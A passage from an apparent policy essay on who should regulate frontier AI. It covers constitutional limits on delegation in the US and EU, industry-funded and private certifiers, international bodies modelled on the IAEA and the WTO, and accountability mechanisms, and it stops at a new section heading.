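If Congress alone can change the list, voters can hold someone responsible for every addition, but adding a new danger might take years. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, wants any law that overrides state safety laws to create a regime "that can evolve in time". Andrew Freedman, head of the group Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules will not work for a technology that is hard to measure and changes so fast. In its framework, Anthropic expects the list of dangers to need adjusting but does not assign the job to anyone.

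If the regulator can add dangers itself, the list no longer limits it. The regulator would also have a motive to add them, since each one would justify more staff and money, and it would be blamed for a disaster it had left off the list. Leaving the decision to a minister solves the accountability problem, but a minister could add a danger to punish one company or refuse to add one to protect another.

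A legislature could keep two lists. The first would contain dangers that developers must test for and report on. The regulator could add to this list after publishing its evidence and consulting outsiders, because another test costs a company relatively little and produces information that everyone can use. The second would contain dangers that justify blocking a model, and only the legislature could add to it permanently. In an emergency, a minister could move a danger from the first list to the second for a few weeks, an arrangement based on the 28-day rule for Britain's Financial Policy Committee.

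Removing a danger from the regulator's list should also require a vote. Dropping cyberattacks would be as large a choice as adding them, and the regulated companies would have good reason to ask the regulator to drop them.

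## What constitutional law allows

A legislature that gives an AI regulator a list of dangers and powers must also satisfy the courts, whose conditions for delegation only partly match Tucker's. American courts are much less strict than Tucker about how clearly a statute must state an agency's goal, but they now forbid most of the job security he considers part of independence. The EU's top court has been more concerned with how much discretion an agency receives.

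### How much guidance Congress must give

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not delegate it. Congress may let an agency decide how to carry out a law, as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Judges ask whether Congress has made clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends.

The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how the test works. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' total expected revenue and charges each company that percentage of its expected revenue. In early 2022 the rate was 25.2%. The challengers argued that Congress had to set the rate itself or at least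 cap it.

The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The statute required the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the subsidies, which ruled out collecting more than they cost. It also limited the subsidies to services that were essential, affordable and already used by most households. A cap might restrain officials less than these limits do. For example, a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would have passed the challengers' test while leaving the agency free to do almost anything.

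Courts could therefore uphold an AI statute that gives no figure for tolerable risk. Congress could let officials update the tests, since the Court accepted that the FCC may change which services it subsidises as technology develops, if it keeps to the statute's criteria. Congress could also fund the agency through a levy with no fixed rate, as it does for the Federal Reserve.

The Court expects more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy, so a statute that said only "make AI safe" would run some risk of being struck down, though a small one. The Harvard Law Review's note on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and counts only two times the Court has used it to strike down a statute, both in 1935. Passing this test is little evidence that a delegation is legitimate, since even the FCC's vague public-interest mandate satisfies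 the courts. Tucker has proposed a stricter rule for independent agencies.

### Large powers need clear words

Judges look harder at whether a statute grants the power an agency claims. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act did not clearly let the EPA set emissions limits designed to move electricity generation away from coal.

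*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) took away another advantage by ending the courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress has left officials a choice, such as which tests to require, judges still respect it, but they determine how far it extends. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, Justice Elena Kagan cited *Loper Bright* when she read the FCC's powers narrowly. That reading helped save the statute but left the agency with less power.

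These rules make it risky to use an old or vague law against a frontier model. The commerce secretary's June letter to Anthropic relied on a new reading of export law. A court would not have had to accept that reading, although judges often defer more to the government on national security. A statute that expressly lets an official block a model avoids most of this risk. It also requires legislators to vote openly for the power, as Tucker would want.

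### Job security after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. The earlier Court had reasoned that the commission exercised no executive power. The new majority held that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by writing binding rules, deciding cases or suing companies. The president must be able to dismiss the people who lead such work. An agency that ordered a developer to hold back a model would plainly be exercising executive power.

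The majority argued that voters can assign blame only if the president is in charge, and that agencies insulated from the president tend to follow Congress instead of escaping politics. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, answered that Congress and presidents had long agreed to keep some work, including the management of nuclear energy, at a distance from party politics. Tucker's commitment argument is close to hers. But the majority's reasoning did not depend on whether insulation produces better policy, so even strong evidence of a commitment problem in AI would not make an insulated commission constitutional.

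Under the ruling, Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, such as gathering information. The Court also left open the status of specialist courts such as the Tax Court, and of the Federal Reserve, which it compared to two early national banks that had influenced monetary policy without full presidential control. The Fed's victory in *Trump v. Cook* may be limited. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Fed governor Lisa Cook argue her case. Ballotpedia notes that she keeps her post while the lawsuit continues and that the facts may still justify her removal. An AI regulator has no history comparable to the Fed's, and probably would not gain one by being placed inside it.

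Congress can therefore still give an AI regulator a secure budget, but it cannot protect the agency's heads from dismissal by the president. A president who can dismiss officials can usually tell them what to do, so the agency would also have weak control over its instruments. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead restrain presidents through voting rules, such as a quorum or supermajority requirement.

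Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to exempt a model that has failed a safety test. The president could dismiss the two opponents, but the remaining three could not grant the exemption until the Senate had confirmed a replacement. The four-vote rule would make exemptions difficult to grant, and the commitment problem is most serious for exemptions. It would not stop a president from telling officials not to act against a developer that released the model anyway. Requiring four votes to block a model would weaken the regulator.

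Congress also has to consider that courts may strike down the commissioners' protection from removal. The Supreme Court has usually struck out such protections and left the agency's powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the *Slaughter* ruling, worried that presidents would thus acquire powers that Congress had meant for independent bodies. Congress might then have to override a veto to take them back. A cautious AI statute would provide that the agency's most dangerous powers lapse if it loses its independence.

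### Discretion in the European Union

The EU's main rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). An Italian steel company challenged charges on scrap metal that private-law bodies had calculated for the High Authority, the forerunner of the European Commission. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if courts could review their use against objective criteria. It could not delegate enough discretion to let the recipient make economic policy. This rule is stricter than the American test and closer to Tucker's, because it keeps large policy choices away from the agency.

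The Court relaxed the rule in 2014. Britain had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, to ban short selling in an emergency. (Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back more cheaply.) The agency could act only if a threat to markets or financial stability crossed borders and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and its bans lapsed after three months unless it renewed them. The agency still had to make difficult judgements, but the Court accepted the power because legislation confined those judgements.

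An EU agency with an emergency power to withdraw AI models might pass if the law described the emergency as carefully. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is much looser. The Act avoids this problem by giving the main powers over general-purpose models to the Commission itself. The AI Office, which does the work, is part of a Commission department rather than a separate body, so *Meroni* does not restrict it. That is probably one reason for the arrangement. Another is speed, since the Commission could create the office by its own decision in January 2024, before the Act became law.

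The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can generally fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover if it refuses. The AI Office officials who would make these decisions work for commissioners who also want Europe's AI industry to grow. EU treaties forbid those commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the office is partly insulated from national elections, but it has little independence from the Commission's other aims.

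### An industry-funded regulator

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving much of the work to a body outside government. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit corporation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund it. FINRA can fine or expel them, and they can appeal to the SEC, which supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court.

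Under Hassabis's plan, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. If the tests uncovered major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the start, according to Axios' *AI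 godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

American courts limit how far private bodies may govern other people. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let boards of coal companies propose prices, which a government agency could approve, change or reject. *Consumers' Research* applied the same distinction to the private company that runs the FCC's subsidy fund. The company estimates the costs and the FCC makes the decision. The Court gave no weight to how often the FCC changed the estimates. An AI agency could therefore lawfully accept nearly every recommendation from an industry body, even if the public reasonably suspected that the industry was regulating itself.

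In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue. Expulsion is FINRA's harshest penalty, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that it could have shut Alpine out of the securities business altogether. If developers needed the new body's certificate to release a model, withdrawing it would be just as serious.

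Congress can repair some of these defects. In 2022 another appeals court ruled against a private horse-racing regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could reject its rules only on narrow grounds. Congress responded by letting the commission change the rules itself, but lawsuits over the regulator's enforcement powers continued.

Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, thinks no such repair would be enough. He argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without having been appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers. His group made this argument in a brief in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, and FINRA continues to operate. But judges may be more willing to take the argument seriously after *Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court insisted that people who execute federal law answer to the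 president.

Defenders of the model reply that the government stays in charge. Mark Thomas, whom Morgan quotes, stresses that the supervising agency can direct or veto what the private body does. Cato would go further and split up the work. Private organisations would develop tests, run them and audit companies. A federal agency would compel disclosure, impose penalties and block releases, or at least review such decisions before they took effect. Separate private bodies would cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, each under an agency with existing expertise in the field, and CAISI would set common minimum standards.

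This version seems the easiest to defend in court, but it gives up some of the speed that made a private body attractive. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, hoped the government could keep its power in reserve, like a shotgun behind a door. By 1975 Congress was disappointed enough with self-regulation to greatly expand the SEC's control. Cato recognises that closer supervision causes delay, and proposes fixed deadlines for the agency's reviews.

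Lawful supervision would not settle who controls the body from day to day. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public governors' own interests can shift. They propose letting developers pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining "safe". They also point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, a problem FINRA has never had.

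### Competing private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer that chose to join would have to meet its certifier's standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by somebody else's misuse of its models could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

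Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because a disaster caused by another client's poorly checked model could expose them to lawsuits too. But if one certifier served half the industry, the commission might hesitate to punish so many companies for one failure.

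Developers can stay out, so they would struggle to argue that a private body was governing them against their will. Victims have no such choice, and a private certificate would take away their right to sue, so a court might still want a public official to approve the certificate. Ball would also have Congress appoint some of the commissioners, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that congressional appointees may not enforce federal law. Licensing certifiers would probably count as enforcement, so at the federal level the president would have to appoint the commissioners and could dismiss them.

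Ball's plan also includes no power to block a model. A developer that refused certification could release any model and accept the risk of being sued.

### An order to block a model

Suppose a test shows that a new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, and the developer still wants to release it. Whether an order to stop the release would be lawful depends largely on who issues it.

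| Who issues the order | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Commerce secretary, under a statute that names the danger and the power | Lawful if the secretary follows the statute and gives sound reasons |
| Commerce secretary, under a general law that does not mention AI models | Open to challenge as a major question |
| Commission whose members the president may not dismiss | The protection falls, but the power to block probably survives |
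| Industry body, with immediate effect | Probably unlawful |
| Industry body recommends, and a federal official decides | Probably lawful under current precedent |
| Federal court, at the government's request | Lawful if the statute provides for it |

The statute's wording would still affect how much judges deferred to the secretary. If the statute banned the "release" of such a model and the developer shared it with only 20 business partners, judges would decide for themselves whether that was a release. If the statute let the secretary determine which safeguards were adequate, judges would mostly check the secretary's reasoning.

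Anthropic's leaked draft would send the decision to judges with life tenure, who are harder to remove than any regulator. This would protect a developer from a president who wants to punish it. It would do much less to protect the public from a president who wants a dangerous model released, because a court cannot act until the executive brings a case.

### A fully insulated American regulator

Congress cannot lawfully create an AI regulator modeled on the Federal Reserve, with officials who are protected from dismissal by the president and can write binding rules, fine developers and block models. It could probably create a testing office that is fully insulated from political control. The Government Accountability Office is a partial precedent. Its head serves a 15-year term and the president cannot dismiss him, but the Supreme Court held in 1986 that he may not execute the laws, because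 Congress can remove him. The head of an AI testing office could have similar job security, and the office could choose its own tests and be funded by a levy. It could publish its findings about a model but could not issue orders.

Such an office would need access to models before release. Congress could require developers to give it that access, but an executive official or a court would have to enforce the requirement. The commerce secretary could hold the power to block a release, and would have to explain any decision to ignore a published warning.

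States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, not a governor's. California could protect the heads of an AI regulator from dismissal and let them block models within the state, if its own constitution allowed this and Congress did not override the law.

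## Delegation by states to an international AI body

A regulator in California or Washington has little power over a model that a company trains and keeps in another country, but a pathogen made with that model's help could spread worldwide. Governments, companies and researchers have therefore proposed an international body for AI. Its powers would come from states, many of which are rivals and any of which could leave.

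### Why states delegate, and how they keep control

Hawkins and colleagues find that states delegate to international organizations for much the same reasons that politicians delegate at home. A shared agency saves each country from employing its own specialists. It can also check whether countries that distrust one another are keeping their promises. For example, after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had destroyed its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq refused to let American troops check, but both sides accepted UN inspectors (Tierney 2008, *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*).

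States are less likely to delegate when they want different things, or when the international body's voting rules do not match their real power. Both obstacles are serious for AI. The United States and China would be very unlikely to accept a body that gave every country an equal vote on their companies' models, and other countries might not join one that those two controlled.

States control an international agency by screening candidates, so that the person they appoint already shares their aims. They also monitor the agency through reports and audits, and can punish it by cutting its budget, dismissing its head or taking the task away. Hawkins and colleagues count the money and effort this takes among the losses from delegating, along with agency slack, which is independent action by the agency that the states don't want. Even so, Hawkins and colleagues think effective control is no harder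 to design for an international agency than for a domestic one.

However, sharing an agent can weaken monitoring. Suppose an audit costs $6 million and is worth $4 million to each of three states. It is worth $12 million to them together, but no state gains enough to pay for it alone. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* describes this problem among legislators, who may monitor an agency too little because what one learns also reaches the others. A treaty can solve the problem by requiring members to share the cost.

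### How voting rules protect an agent

Tierney distinguishes multiple principals from a collective principal. An agent has multiple principals if each can instruct or punish it separately, as the European Parliament and the EU's Council of Ministers can with the European Commission. A collective principal is a group that must reach a decision before it can instruct the agent. Most international organizations answer to a collective principal, so a single government usually cannot give them orders.

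How easily a group of states can act depends on its voting rule. NATO's council needs unanimity. At the World Bank, where votes depend on shares, Tierney calculates that as few as eight of 181 states could form a majority. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, treat the choice of voting rule as separate from delegation. States delegate when they give work to international officials, and they pool authority when they give up their national vetoes over joint decisions.

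Suppose three states rate AI rules on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a ban on frontier development). State A's ideal is 2, B's is 4 and C's is 9, and each prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal. They have created an agency, and its officials set the policy at 8.

- **Unanimity.** A and B want to bring the policy down, but C refuses. The officials are safe anywhere from 2 to 9, because any move down within that range hurts C and any move up hurts A. Only outside it, at 10 for instance, would all three agree on a change.
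- **Majority rule.** A and B vote to move the policy from 8 to 4. If the officials had chosen 3, B and C would have raised it to 4. No other policy can beat 4, so the officials cannot stray from it for long.
- **Majority rule with a veto for C.** A and B can no longer bring the policy down without C. The officials are now safe anywhere from 4 to 9.

A veto therefore protects the officials as well as the state that holds it, as happened with the Iraq inspections. In 1991 the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members each have a veto, gave the inspectors wide authority to choose sites. Its members later disagreed about how tough the inspections should be. The inspectors set up an intelligence unit despite American objections, and in 1995 they set up a unit to uncover hidden weapons work despite Russian objections. When Russia and France complained in 1998 that the inspections were too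 aggressive, the inspectors carried on while they waited for an instruction from the whole Council. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States could do very little to change what the inspectors' successors reported.

Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had thought these inspectors had little autonomy. Tierney's later account seems more convincing, because the inspectors repeatedly resisted pressure from powerful states. They also appear to have done their job, since American investigators with far more money and staff searched Iraq after the invasion and found none of the banned weapons. But the inspectors could only report, while member states kept the power to enforce, and the inspections did not prevent the war.

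### The chain from voter to international official

An American voter helps elect a president, who appoints an ambassador, who is one of many members of a governing board. The board chooses a director, who supervises the officials. Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, call such long chains a persistent problem in the study of these bodies. At each step, those given authority can depart from the wishes of those who gave it, and a voter who dislikes the result can punish only the president.

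The political theorist Robert Dahl (1999) argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* that an international organization is not a democracy and probably cannot be one. Citizens already find it hard to control their own country's foreign policy. Dahl saw no reason to expect that people in many countries could control a shared institution as well as they control their governments at home. Proper public debate would also require parties and candidates to compete for office internationally.

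A reply in the same book, *A comment on Dahl's skepticism*, points out that it is unclear what democratic voting would mean among members that differ vastly in population and are not all democracies. One vote per state would give Iceland as much say as India, whereas one vote per person would give China and India about a third of the world's votes. Chinese citizens also could not freely choose who cast their votes.

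Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, argues that critics hold international bodies to a democratic ideal that no country meets. Real democracies also insulate central banks, courts and technical regulators from electoral pressure, partly because most citizens have little time for most issues and narrow interests can capture elected politicians. Moravcsik would ask of an international AI body whether democracies commonly insulate the same kind of task at home.

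Moravcsik thinks the European Union passes the test. When he wrote, its power to tax was capped at about 1.3% of the economy, and it had about a fortieth as many officials as the comparable US federal workforce. Ordinary laws needed between 70% and 100% of the weighted votes in the Council of Ministers. EU officials had the most freedom in fields such as central banking and competition policy, which many member states also insulate from direct political control. Moravcsik doubts that his conclusion applies everywhere, because it depends on national governments being influential, democratic and competent. An AI body that included China would not meet that condition in full.

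His comparison is still useful. If a democracy should not let its own insulated officials decide how much AI risk to accept, it has even less reason to let international officials decide. Testing is a better candidate for delegation to either group.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, look for a standard of legitimacy that requires more than legality but less than full democracy. They reject the view that an institution is legitimate whenever states have consented to it, because a government that violates its own citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies counts for more but is not enough, because a weak country may have no real alternative to joining, officials will make many decisions that no voter considered, and democracies may ignore the interests of foreigners. A worldwide democracy could in theory represent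 everyone, but the necessary institutions and shared public debate do not exist.

They propose instead that an institution must avoid serious and persistent injustice, bring benefits that the feasible alternatives would not, and live up to its own stated goals and procedures. Democracies that respect rights should normally have to keep consenting, perhaps by reaffirming the treaty periodically. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the institution's goals and get them revised. This last condition suits AI because any goal states write now may soon look mistaken. It also means an AI body working only from secret evidence would have a weak claim to legitimacy, even if every government had signed the treaty.

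### Nuclear safeguards

People who want an international AI regulator often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards, on their nuclear material.

The agency's objective is unusually precise. It must detect in good time if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of material, defined as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Either amount might be roughly enough to make a first bomb.

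Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras between visits. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80. It should have 520 left. If inspectors find only 511, the missing 9 kilograms exceed the 8 that count as a significant quantity, and the plant has to explain the gap. Even for plutonium, measurement has limits, since a 1% error on 800 kilograms is also 8 kilograms.

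Safeguards fit Tucker's criteria well. States chose the goal, everyone can tell from the number what counts as failure, and inspectors do not decide how many bombs are acceptable. The main weakness was undeclared material. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. The agency's governing board responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. Each country decides whether to accept it, so the officials could not expand their own powers.

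Enforcement has worked less well than detection. In 1992 the agency's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The board reported the case to the Security Council the next year, but governments could not agree on a response that worked. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

The treaty is also a bargain over who may have nuclear weapons. Five countries could keep theirs for the time being and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the others agreed not to acquire any in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many of the others complain that the five have not kept their promise. A treaty that let today's AI leaders keep their models but stopped everyone else from building similar ones would invite the same complaint.

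### The WTO's Appellate Body

In 1995 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) created an Appellate Body of seven judges to hear appeals in trade disputes. Its rulings took effect unless every member, including the country that had won, voted to reject them. This is the unanimity rule from the three-state example, under which the agent can choose almost any policy without being overruled. Members could also adopt their own interpretation of a trade agreement by a three-quarters vote, but they never used this power to correct the judges.

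The United States complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, treated its past rulings as binding precedents and created obligations that members had never negotiated. One long dispute concerned "zeroing", a way to calculate whether a foreign company is dumping goods, or exporting them for less than it charges at home. If a company charges $100 at home and sells one item abroad for $90 and another for $110, its average export price is $100, so on average it has not dumped anything. With zeroing, officials count the $10 shortfall on the first sale but treat the $10 excess on the second as zero, so they find average dumping of $5 and can impose a duty.

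The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. American officials argued that the agreement did not forbid it. Defenders of the rulings answered that the agreement requires a "fair comparison" of prices, and that judges have to decide what unclear words mean. Both arguments have some force. Negotiators had used vague language on a question that greatly affected who gained and who lost, and the judges who settled it were almost impossible to overrule.

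However, appointments to the Appellate Body also required unanimity. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. Each appeal needed three members, and in December 2019 only one remained. A country that loses a case can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing, because the body cannot hear the appeal. The EU, China and others agreed in 2020 on a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves, without the United States.

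No single state could overturn a ruling, but any state could stop the Appellate Body from working by blocking appointments. An AI body could avoid this by keeping officials in post until members agree on successors, or by letting a large majority appoint them. Even then, a powerful state could withdraw or fail to comply. Thatcher and colleagues note that governments sometimes do not comply, as with European responses to the Basel Committee's banking standards. Withdrawal ends the delegation for that state, while the body continues for the rest.

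### Proposals for an international AI body

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023), then leaders of OpenAI, suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects. It could inspect AI systems, restrict how companies used them and require audits. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a body that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its own regulator enforced the international standards, and members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with countries that failed.

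Governments have so far preferred less powerful bodies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence on AI without telling governments what to do. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai.

Any body with binding powers would need to include the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based. In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". These statements express a shared purpose, but an inspector could not check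 whether either country was keeping to it.

The proposals combine four tasks that differ greatly in how well they meet Tucker's criteria. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Task | Clarity | Monitorability | Agreement among states | Distributive stakes | Ready to delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | High for narrow questions | High if the evidence is public | Fairly high, with American doubts about the UN | Low | Yes |
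| Standards for testing | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low to medium | Yes, as recommendations |
| Standards for acceptable risk | Low | Low | Low | Very high | No |
| Verification | High once a treaty sets a limit | Medium at declared sites, low elsewhere | Low so far | High | Only as a trial |
| Enforcement | Low | High for sanctions, low for their effect | Very low | Very high | No |

States can delegate scientific assessment to an international panel, which can report what models are able to do, how well safeguards work and where experts disagree. Other scientists can check the panel's reasoning, and governments lose no legal power when it publishes findings they dislike. But in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members, so even this task does not have full support.

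The voting rule also matters. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line and by consensus, so any one of them can hold up a sentence. The International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025, instead gave its writers the final say over its contents, although some 30 countries nominated advisers. The second arrangement gives states less control, but it gives readers more reason to trust the result. States take little risk by accepting it because a panel cannot give orders.

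**Standard-setting.** Countries could agree on test methods without agreeing on a pass mark. A common method would let a regulator in Kenya or Japan use a test result from Britain. The network of government AI safety institutes launched in November 2024 has already run joint tests, but China was not among its ten founding members. An international body could start recommending methods to all countries now and let each set its own pass mark. A costly test would disadvantage small developers and poor countries, but states could share the equipment.

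Setting a worldwide pass mark is a different kind of decision because it requires countries to give up different things. A country with leading AI companies gives up profits and perhaps military advantage when it accepts a strict limit. Other countries give up early access to useful models, though they run much of the same risk. Governments would therefore have to negotiate the pass mark themselves and answer for it at home.

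To verify compliance with an AI treaty, inspectors need something they can count, and the best candidate is the specialised chips that developers use to train models. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above a certain size, and a company secretly used 10% of the chips at a declared data centre for one. If inspectors could tell what any chip had been used for, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one chip from the banned run.

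This calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about, a flaw that nuclear safeguards also had before 1991. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but a company could spread the work over many smaller sites. The limit would also become outdated. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a training run within the limit could produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, do not become more dangerous over time. A dangerous model, once trained, can also be copied onto a few storage drives.

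Inspectors would also see commercial and military secrets. The United States and China could start with a small trial, perhaps counting chips at a few data centres that each side chose. It would prove little about compliance, but would show whether the equipment worked and whether inspectors could protect secrets. Full verification has to wait until both countries accept a limit, because there is nothing definite to verify yet.

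An international body with power to shut down a data centre or impose sanctions would need the consent of the countries it was most likely to act against. The United States and China would probably not join without vetoes, and if each had one, neither would face punishment. Civil aviation avoids this problem by leaving enforcement to national governments. A UN agency sets safety standards for airlines and audits how well each country applies them, but it does not ground aircraft. The United States uses the same standards to decide which countries' airlines may add new American routes. Governments could likewise use an AI body's published findings when deciding whom to sell chips to, and their own voters or legislatures could hold them responsible for the decision.

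That would give most of the power to countries that make chips or have large markets. Most countries have no frontier developer and little leverage over others. They could face restrictions because their regulators lacked trained staff, even if nobody there was building a dangerous model. Any body that assessed countries would therefore need to offer help before it reported a failure, as aviation officials do with states that lack inspectors.

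States without frontier developers would also have a claim to some of the benefits. The nuclear treaty offered peaceful technology in return for restraint, and an AI treaty could offer access to tested models, computing power for public research or early warning of dangerous abilities. Governments should decide who pays for this, and whether a cap on AI development preserves the leader's lead or lets others catch up. The decision about the cap could affect the military balance between the United States and China as well as market share between companies, so neither government is likely to leave it to international officials.

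## Accountability when the criteria are not met

Governments are unlikely to let international officials decide how fast AI should develop, but their own officials already make major decisions about it. For example, the US commerce secretary forced two models off the market in June 2026, although Congress had never set an acceptable level of risk. Where reform cannot fix a failed criterion, Tucker would keep the power under political control. But ministers' decisions need checks too. If a legislature wants officials to act before it has met the criteria, it can try to make up for the unmet ones with other forms of accountability.

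### Information, debate and consequences

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an official and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The official must explain and justify what he did, the forum can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. A regulator that publishes its test results but never has to answer questions about them is transparent but not accountable. Consulting the public on a draft rule is not accountability either, because it happens before officials act.

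The consequences can come from a body other than the forum. An audit office usually cannot enforce its advice, but it reports to a parliament that can put pressure on the minister.

It is hard to hold anyone to account for a decision that many people helped make. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos model, including the cyber director, the treasury secretary and the staff secretary. A statute can reduce this problem by naming one person to sign an order and answer for it.

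*Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from institutions that respond to what citizens want, mainly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve citizens' common problems. Scharpf argues that strength in one does not fully make up for weakness in the other, and that policies that hurt important interests need stronger justification. An AI regulator is weak in both, because voters have not settled what they want from it and cannot see its results.

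Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output, including its openness. Most substitutes for Tucker's criteria improve this process. They can also help a legislature decide when to step in, which matters because Scharpf's account of independent agencies requires that ordinary legislation can reverse their choices.

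### A yearly remit and published principles

If a statute gives only a vague objective, a minister can make it more precise in a public remit. New Zealand did this in the government's contract with its central bank. After the 1996 election a new government widened the inflation target from 0–2% to 0–3%, and in 2002 ministers changed it to 1–3%. Both times, the bank still set interest rates. An AI remit could set the hazard levels for the year. It would bind the regulator, unlike the recommendations that Britain's Financial Policy Committee receives.

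But the minister, not the legislature, sets the remit and could loosen it before an election. Developers would have little reason to trust a safety level that changed every year.

The regulator can also publish operating principles that explain how it will use its discretion. Since 1968 the US Justice Department has issued guidelines on which mergers it is likely to challenge. The guidelines do not bind judges, but judges often use them, sometimes to rule against the government.

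Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that the standard behind the order would essentially halt all new releases if the government applied it to every developer. Outsiders could not tell in June whether this was fair, because officials had published no standard. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic called for a consistent way to assess methods of bypassing a model's safeguards.

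Officials who write their own operating principles can also change them. In 1982 the Justice Department issued merger guidelines that were more permissive than the previous ones, and Congress never voted on the change. Operating principles are therefore a poor place to set the tolerable level of AI risk.

### Checking a regulator whose results are invisible

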